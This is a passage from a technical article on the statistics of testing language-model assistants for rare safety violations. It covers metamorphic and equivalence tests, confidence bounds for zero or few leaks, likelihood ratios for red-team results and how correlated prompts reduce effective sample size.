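4. Shuffle the 2k answers and repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain a p-value.

P₀ shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. With 50 answers to each prompt, P₀ contains 1,225 scores and P₁ contains 2,500. The scores are not independent, because each answer contributes to many of them, so the tester must shuffle the answers, not the scores.

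The researchers asked nine models a medical question, then asked it again after adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to make little difference and four other roles to change the answers. GPT-4's answers changed significantly for none of the medical roles, but for only two of the others, the comedian and the conference reviewer. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others.

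These results depend heavily on the embedding model and on the measure used in step 3. With the researchers' usual embedding model, none of the eight medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's answers, but all eight did with each of three other embedding models. In one comparison of measures, two of the eight roles were significant with the usual measure and all eight with each of three others. Rauba and colleagues' table does not support their view that significance decisions are fairly consistent across measures. A tester could get very different results by trying several measures and reporting the most convenient one.

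They also suggest a way to calibrate the method. In questions about heart disease, they changed some details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as the cholesterol level. They then counted how often the test detected a change in the answers for each group. The shop's tester could do the same, using invariance relations for the first kind of change and contrast relations for the second.

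The shop can use a test of meaning to find prompts worth reading, but it should base its safety claim on a count of leaks, even if the test is well calibrated. A politer question may get a politer refusal, which is a real change in meaning but not a violation. One leak in 50 answers is a violation, but it may barely affect the similarity scores.

### A null hypothesis that allows for harmless rewording

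Any change to a prompt, even a comma, changes the scores the model computes for its tokens, so two prompts almost never have exactly the same leak rate. A test of equality will therefore reject almost any invariance relation if the samples are large enough, even if the difference is too small to matter. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 10.5%. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the test detects the difference about 7% of the time. With 58,000 it does so about 80% of the time, and with 200,000 almost always.

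In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) told Llama 3 8B that "RA Fisher was a statistician" and asked whether he was great. The model answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" instead. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value from Fisher's exact test was close to zero. The difference is real, but a user who considers the two questions identical would not want the test to report it.

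Their solution is to change the null hypothesis. The tester lists rewordings that should count as harmless, and the null hypothesis becomes that the new prompt behaves like at least one of them. For yes-or-no answers, the tester estimates the rate p̂ⱼ for each of m harmless rewordings, using r answers each, and the rate p̂′ for the new prompt. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest rewording:

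T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, over j = 1, …, m.

The tester rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold, ε. More rewordings cover the harmless range better, but they also make it more likely that one estimate lands near p̂′ by chance, which hides a real difference. The researchers therefore choose m, r and ε together within a fixed budget of answers.

They tried it with 72 ways of introducing Fisher, such as "Prof. Ronald A. Fisher worked as a biostatistician". In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, the procedure selected 26 rewordings, 192,307 answers to each and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points. Across repeated runs, the test rarely reported a difference because of the dots in "R.A.". It was more likely to report one when the prompt called Fisher a eugenicist than when it called him a geneticist.

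The method needs a very large number of answers. The smallest number for which the researchers could guarantee a false alarm rate below 10% was 2 million. The whole experiment used about 24 million one-word answers, which took 100 hours on one graphics chip and cost about $200. Longer answers from a larger model would cost far more. The guarantee also assumes that the rates of the harmless rewordings are spread evenly over a range, but the measured rates were not.

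A more serious objection for safety testing is that if one of the "harmless" rewordings makes the assistant leak 40% of the time, a new prompt that makes it leak just as often will pass. The tester should therefore check the leak rate of each rewording before adding it to the list.

### Showing that two prompts are equivalent

A test that finds no difference does not show that there is none. Yoo's version of statistical metamorphic testing returns "pass" whenever the test does not reject equality, so a program is more likely to pass if the tester runs it fewer times. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues called passing a faulty program the "much more important" error and calculated how large a difference their tests could reliably detect. When Rauba and colleagues used prompts of 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect. The longer prompts may have made the model more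 consistent or only made its changes harder to detect.

As Singh puts it, "Detection is not certification". To certify invariance, the tester first chooses a margin, m, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is then that the prompts differ by at least that much:

H₀: |c(x′) − c(x)| ≥ m.

The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis of one test is that the follow-up rate is at least m higher, and that of the other is that it is at least m lower. The prompts count as equivalent within the margin if both tests reject at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% interval for the difference lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

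The table applies this to four possible results, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Leaks on source and follow-up | p-value for equality | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 and 9 of 50 | 5.1% | 3.7 to 24.8 | Neither different nor equivalent |
| 2 of 50 and 2 of 50 | 100% | −7.9 to 7.9 | Neither different nor equivalent |
| 62 of 620 and 62 of 620 | 100% | −2.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent |
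| 2,000 of 20,000 and 2,200 of 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 to 1.5 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |

In the second row, the counts are identical, but the samples are too small to exclude a difference of almost 8 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, has real examples of the last row. For four models, McNemar's test found a difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

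If both prompts have the same leak rate, p, the number of answers needed for each prompt is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.282 from the power, because an 80% chance of passing both tests means each may fail only 10% of the time. At a 10% leak rate and a 5-point margin, n is 617, the number of answers the tester needs to each prompt.

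Singh uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which allows each test to fail 20% of the time. In this example, that gives about 445 answers, but the power is 60% instead of the stated 80%. The sample sizes in Singh's tables should be about 39% larger. The smaller sizes are large enough if the tester needs only one of the two tests, for instance to show that the follow-up prompt is less than 5 points worse.

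These numbers assume that both prompts have the same true leak rate, in which case halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. If the follow-up prompt actually leaks 12% of the time and the source prompt 10%, the difference is only 3 points below the margin, and the tester needs about 1,340 answers to each prompt.

Pairing can reduce the number. When the tester collects one answer to each version of many prompts, the share of pairs that disagree replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. Singh found that pairing reduced the requirement by a factor of about four across the 1,707 comparisons. The reduction depends on how much the leak rate varies between prompts. If every prompt leaks 10% of the time, 18% of pairs disagree by chance, which equals 2p(1 − p), so pairing doesn't reduce the number. If instead a tenth of the prompts always leak and the rest never do, no pairs disagree.

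The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results and explain the choice. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a margin stated in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin to compare eight models at the ceiling of a measure called fidelity deviation. The reason it gives is that the high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points away. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

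For the shop, a 5-point margin would be far too wide, because a prompt that leaks 0.1% of the time and one that leaks 4% of the time would count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.1 points and a leak rate of 0.1%, the tester would need about 17,000 answers to each prompt. Like the other relations, equivalence puts no limit on the leak rate itself.

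## How many independent samples it takes to bound a violation rate

To show that the assistant's leak rate is below the shop's limit of 0.1%, the tester has to draw requests from the pool, count the leaks and calculate how high the true rate could still be. The calculation assumes independent trials, so its result is too low if many of the requests are paraphrases of each other.

### When there are no violations

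As with the bent coin, the 95% upper confidence bound after n clean trials is the violation rate p at which a clean run of that length has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications. Thirty operations without a complication are still compatible with a complication rate of almost 10%.

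The rule gives a bound that is slightly too high for small samples. After 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which gives 25.6%.

The table shows how many clean trials the exact formula requires.

| Upper bound | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 54% more.

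Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, and Nazeri and colleagues report a two-sided 99% interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one, so its upper end after n clean trials is about 3.7/n. A tester who used it without noticing would need 3,688 clean trials to reach the 0.1% limit instead of 2,995.

### When there are a few violations

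The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of violations. If the tester sees x violations in n trials, the bound is the rate p at which x or fewer violations would occur 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, …, x.

With x = 0, this is the formula for clean trials. One leak in 2,995 trials raises the bound from 0.100% to 0.158%, and two raise it to 0.210%, so either result fails the shop's test.

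A test that allows some violations needs more trials. For a small limit p, it needs about 4.7/p trials to allow one violation, 6.3/p to allow two and 7.8/p to allow three. The table gives exact numbers for the shop's limit of 0.1%, and the chance that an assistant whose true leak rate is below the limit would fail each test.

| Leaks allowed | Trials | Fails if true rate is 0.01% | Fails if true rate is 0.02% | Fails if true rate is 0.05% |
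|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 8% | 25% | 69% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 2.6% | 13% | 61% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

All four plans pass an assistant exactly at the limit no more than 5% of the time, so allowing some leaks does not weaken the test against unsafe assistants. The larger plans pass safe assistants more often. The plan that allows no leaks needs the fewest samples, but it fails an assistant whose leak rate is a tenth of the limit about a quarter of the time.

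An assistant that leaks at half the limit will probably fail whichever of the four plans the tester uses. A plan that passes it 82% of the time needs about 19,440 trials and allows up to 12 leaks. So the tester should estimate the assistant's leak rate from a small pilot run before choosing a plan.

The tester also has to choose the plan before testing starts. If they start with the 2,995-trial plan, see one leak and then decide to continue to 4,742 trials, an assistant exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. Its total probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

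### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, based on the fact that the average of a large number of independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed share of violations, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no violations, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, even after one trial. This wrongly implies that the model is certain never to leak. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the common approximations cannot be applied when a study records no adverse events. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because if no observed result is a violation, no resample can contain one.

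Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true score. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores and 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

That figure is an average over true scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the intervals are much worse near zero. If the true violation rate is 1%, 100 trials contain no violations 37% of the time, so the interval misses the true rate at least that often. The paper's full title warns against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for rare violations even 1,000 may be too few, because the approximation needs a reasonable number of violations. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 trials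 also contain no violations 37% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval. Ortin also uses Wilson's interval for pass-or-fail results. After n trials without a violation, its one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.71/(n + 2.71), where 2.71 is 1.645². For the Bayesian interval, the tester starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each violation rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, x violations in n trials give the distribution Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and its 95th percentile is the upper limit. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives Beta(½ + x, ½ + n − x).

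The methods differ in how many clean trials they require before the upper limit falls below 0.1%.

| Method | Clean trials needed | Chance that a model exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 | 99.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys' prior | 1,920 | 15% |
| Wilson | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2,994 | 5.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2,995 | 5.0% |

The shop should use Clopper–Pearson because a certification test has to keep false certification at or below 5% for every violation rate above the limit. Clopper–Pearson guarantees this, while Wilson's interval does not. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious because its intervals are usually wider than they need to be, which is a fair objection when the goal is to describe a model's accuracy rather than to certify it.

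The two Bayesian rows also show how much the prior matters when there are no violations. Statisticians often call both priors "noninformative", yet one requires over 1,000 more trials than the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using a prior that represents what people know, because noninformative priors can give conflicting results. It also warns against using a cautious upper bound in later calculations. After 2,995 clean trials, using the 0.1% bound as the leak rate would give 100 leaks in the next 100,000 requests, but the expected number under a uniform prior is only 33.

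### Comparing two models takes more trials

Suppose the shop is considering a new model that might halve the leak rate from 1% to 0.5%. To detect the improvement with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the tester needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials of each model. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, this is about 3,680, or 7,360 in total. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 per model. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 4,070 per model even when it is one-sided. At the shop's much lower rates, telling 0.1% from 0.05% would take about 37,000 trials of each model.

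*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for 1% and 0.5% and contrasts them with the 299 clean trials that bound one model's rate at 1%. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because a model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail the 299-trial test 78% of the time. Giving that model an 82% chance of passing takes about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 violations allowed. Comparing two models takes roughly four times that many trials in total, not the 25 times that the contrast implies.

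Popular safety benchmarks are too small to reliably detect small changes in a low violation rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In Kaur's simulations, a test of that size detected a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, and none of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed reached 80%.

For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that one model is better. The tester draws thousands of possible rates from each model's Beta distribution and counts how often the first model's rate is higher. If the first model gives 5 harmful answers to 520 prompts and the second gives 2, the probability that the first has the higher rate is about 86%. This probability is easier to interpret than a p-value, but it depends on the prior.

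### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur also calculates how strongly a result favours one violation rate over another. Kaur works at a security vendor, but the figures come from simple formulas and recalculating them gives the same results.

The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kaur compares a higher rate, p, with half that rate. For n clean trials the ratio is

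Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A person's odds on the higher rate after the test should equal their odds before it multiplied by Λ₀. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%.

For one harmful answer, the ratio is Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹. For 520 prompts, the table shows which rate each result favours and by how much.

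| Rates compared | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer if p is above about 0.13%, and weaker if p is below that. In general, the threshold is about 0.69/n, so it falls as the benchmark grows.

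In the first two rows, both results favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, the tester would expect about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. One harmful answer favours the higher rate only if p is below about 0.27%. The two results therefore favour different rates, with the clean one stronger, only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

The ratios also depend on which hypotheses are compared. Here, one harmful answer can favour the higher rate by at most 2 to 1, because the higher rate is only twice the lower one.

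Kaur's table of false certification shows the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers.

| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

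The largest benchmark in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts. Finding no violations on it is good evidence against a violation rate of 1% but not against 0.1%, since a model with a 0.1% rate would have a 12% chance of showing none.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks violation rates of p and p/2 are equally likely. The regulator should require a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less for p against p/2, which takes 915 clean trials if p is 1% and 9,204 if it is 0.1%. For a p of 0.1%, the confidence bound requires 2,995 clean trials, about a third as many. That many clean trials would favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 4.5 to 1.

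A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours "safe" by 9 to 1. Getting the same evidence from clean prompts would take about 4,400 of them in the comparison of violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failure favours "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. Kaur made up these percentages for illustration. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models for the shop, the tester could run the red team against an assistant known to leak. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains.

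### Why testing alone cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers had a similar debate about aircraft software in the 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

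They allowed one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day in use but testers could check an input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. They thought this would rarely help with flight control, where the software receives ten or more inputs a second.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running for a further time t without failing is

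t₀ / (t₀ + t).

With a uniform prior on the violation rate, a system that has passed n trials without a violation has probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of passing the next m. Its chance of passing another n is therefore about even. After 2,995 clean trials, the shop's assistant has a 50% chance of handling the next 2,995 requests without a leak, but a 3% chance of handling the next 100,000.

Stronger prior beliefs can lead to stronger conclusions, but those conclusions then depend more on the beliefs than on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, that person must already have given it a 45.8% chance, which the test raised to only 50%.

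### Adding evidence from outside the test

Later work tried to use prior evidence without assuming too much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that an engineer can rarely justify a complete prior distribution but may be able to justify one statement about it, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

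If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is below some low value ε, and all n trials are clean, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p. The confidence that the rate is at or below p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to self-driving cars. An earlier RAND Corporation study had calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. With a strong prior, their method reduced the requirement to 69 million miles.

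Suppose that reviewing the assistant's access controls makes the shop's engineers 90% confident that its leak rate is below 0.001%. The method then requires 755 clean trials instead of 2,995. If they are 80% confident, it requires 1,574, and if they are 50% confident, it requires 2,973, only 22 fewer than the original number.

The engineers can use fewer trials only if their initial confidence is justified. If only 50% initial confidence was justified, 755 clean trials support a final confidence of 68%, not 95%. The 95% also means something different from Clopper–Pearson confidence, which limits how often an unsafe model passes, whatever anyone believes about it. Under the 755-trial plan, an assistant with a violation rate exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass 47% of the time.

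So strong a prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose previous n products all met their target. With no other evidence, the probability that the next similar product will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 90% confidence requires eight earlier successes. Showing that even one earlier assistant had a leak rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 trials without a leak.

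Conservative Bayesian inference has other costs:

- Failures can be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues found that once failures occur, their method can require 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods. The least favourable prior may then assume that a safe car is so safe that even one failure almost rules it out.
- The least favourable prior depends on the claim. As Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain, a prior that is cautious for an upper bound may not be cautious for predicting how many future requests will be free of failures.
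- The trials may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure rate can still be very likely to produce a long clean run if its results are correlated. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor who allows for this should eventually become less confident as clean runs accumulate.

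Computing has also become much cheaper since 1993. Bounding the violation rate at one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials without a violation, which would cost about $25,000 at the price Acharyya and colleagues paid for one-word answers. Full replies would cost far more, but running that many trials is no longer impossible for software that answers short, separate requests. Methods that deliberately sample rare violations more often can reduce the number of trials needed.

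Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their argument after 20 years. They wrote that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, and that faster computers had made much larger simulated tests feasible. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test software and the oracle are completely trustworthy. If the shop's text search misses one leak in ten, 3 billion clean trials still bound the leak rate at about one in 900 million rather than one in a billion, but they put no bound on the kinds of leak the search can never detect.

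## Counting trials when prompts are related or sampled repeatedly

The shop needs about 3,000 clean trials to show that its assistant's leak rate is below 0.1%. Suppose the old chat logs yield only 100 suitable requests, and the tester sends each one 20 times. If the claim is meant to cover similar requests from future customers, these 2,000 answers provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent trials would. An assistant that has refused a request 19 times will probably refuse it again, so the twentieth answer adds little. Repeating the same 100 requests also doesn't show how the assistant handles other requests, however many times the tester does it.

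### The design effect

Each answer scores 1 if it leaks and 0 otherwise, so each score has variance μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean leak rate. The correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is ρ. It is 0 if one score gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two always match.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Among m answers to one prompt there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρμ(1 − μ), so the number of leaks has variance

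mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = mμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it the same way and divides the number of answers by it to get the effective sample size. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the shop's 2,000 answers provide about as much information as 299 independent trials.

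If each prompt x has its own leak rate p(x) and its answers are otherwise independent, the correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts:

ρ = Var[p(x)] / (μ(1 − μ)).

ρ is 1 if an assistant always leaks on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, and 0 if it leaks with probability 1 in 1,000 on every prompt.

| Answers to each of 100 prompts | Total answers | Effective trials if ρ = 0.3 |
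|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 299 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 326 |

However many times a prompt is sampled, it counts as at most 1/ρ independent trials, so the 100 prompts here count as at most 333. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a model's repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings counted as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

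Ignoring the correlation can change whether a result is statistically significant. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, five times each. With 20 answers per question and ρ = 0.258, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Nine of the questions had exact translations. The models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% of answers to the translations. A test that treated these 360 answers as independent would give a p-value below 0.0001. After allowing for clustering by question, Żatuchin got a p-value of 0.074, which is not significant at the 5% level.

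### Paraphrases and templates

Metamorphic relations add a second level of clustering, because ten wordings of one request will often succeed or fail together. Suppose each family contains k wordings with m answers to each. If two answers to the same wording have correlation ρ₁, and two answers to different wordings in the family have correlation ρ₂, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + m(k − 1)ρ₂.

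The table uses invented correlations of ρ₁ = 0.3 and ρ₂ = 0.2.

| Test built from 100 source requests | Answers | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 20 answers each | 2,000 | 299 |
| Ten wordings, one answer each | 1,000 | 357 |
| Ten wordings, 20 answers each | 20,000 | 468 |

In this example, paraphrasing requests gives more effective trials than repeating them for the same number of answers, but the total cannot exceed 500 however many paraphrases the tester writes. A thousand unrelated requests, answered once each, would count as 1,000 effective trials.

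A model's results on translations of the same question are also correlated. The MGSM benchmark has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this correlation made the standard error of a model's score 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

Templates can reduce the effective sample size even more. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.90 between them. The design effect is about 40, which reduces the effective sample to about 130 and widens a 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. Safety benchmarks also rely on templates, and Kaur points out that even a small correlation matters when many prompts share a template. With 25 prompts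 per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

### These prompts or prompts in general

Clustering matters less if the claim covers only the prompts on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

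Enough repeats remove the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which comes only from variation in the model's answers. Estimates of generalized accuracy are also uncertain because of the choice of questions, and repeats cannot remove that uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

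The shop's original claim concerned requests drawn at random from its own pool. If the tester draws a request at random for each trial, collects one answer and returns the request to the pool, the trials are independent even if the pool is full of paraphrases. But the result applies only to the pool, and a pool built from 100 old conversations may not resemble the requests customers send next year.

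### New prompts or more repeats

For N prompts with m answers each, the variance of the estimated leak rate is

V_between/N + V_within/(Nm),

where V_between is the variance of p(x) between prompts and V_within is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the variance between answers to the same prompt. With a fixed total of T = Nm answers this becomes (m × V_between + V_within)/T, which is smallest when m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of average. To estimate a mean rate, the tester should use as many new prompts as possible and ask each one once.

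This assumes that new prompts cost nothing. Otherwise the best number of answers per prompt is

m = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of an answer) × (V_within / V_between)],

and the ratio of the variances equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. Suppose the shop pays $2 to write and check a request and 2 cents to collect and judge an answer. With ρ = 0.3, the formula gives about 15. A budget of $230 then buys 100 requests with 15 answers each, worth 288 trials, or 113 requests with one answer each, worth 113.

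When the number of prompts is fixed, the first few repeats help most. In an example from Miller, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared such plans on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot study. That plan used the budget for new questions first, then for different wordings once the questions ran out.

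In a safety example, Messing had three judge models label 141 answers, and differences between judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Repeated runs can still help show how precise an estimate is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, then uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a programming benchmark, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

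Finding prompts that fail only sometimes is a different goal, and it requires repeated sampling. Suppose one prompt in ten causes a leak 10% of the time and the others never do. Sending 2,000 prompts once each finds about 20 of the 200 bad ones, while sending 100 prompts 20 times each finds about 9 of the 10 bad ones. The first plan finds more bad prompts, but only the second comes close to finding every bad prompt on a given list. Sampling each prompt only once also gives no estimate of ρ.

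The tester doesn't have to repeat every prompt equally often. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every prompt a few times, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each prompt's estimated standard deviation. A prompt that leaks half the time would get about 3.6 times as many repeats as one that leaks 2% of the time. This works well for estimating an average over a fixed list of prompts, but it can miss rare leaks. A prompt with a 10% leak rate has a 59% chance of producing no leaks in five answers. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no further runs.

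*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) addresses rare failures by predicting how many answers a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe one. To stay within a budget, the method tests prompts less often when it expects them to need more answers. A prompt expected to need four times as many answers as another has half the chance of selection, unless the budget covers everything.

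### Analysing clustered results

Miller, who works at Anthropic, brought cluster-robust standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation. Suppose the shop's 2,000 answers contain 20 leaks, a rate of 1% and an average of 0.2 leaks per prompt. To calculate the standard error, the tester subtracts 0.2 from each prompt's leak count, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root of the sum and divides it by 2,000.

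The standard error is 1.0 percentage point if all 20 leaks came from one prompt and 0.2 points if they came from 20 different prompts. The usual formula gives 0.22 points in both cases. When the prompts form families, the tester adds up the counts by family rather than by prompt, which also accounts for the correlation within each prompt. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements this kind of analysis for repeated answers.

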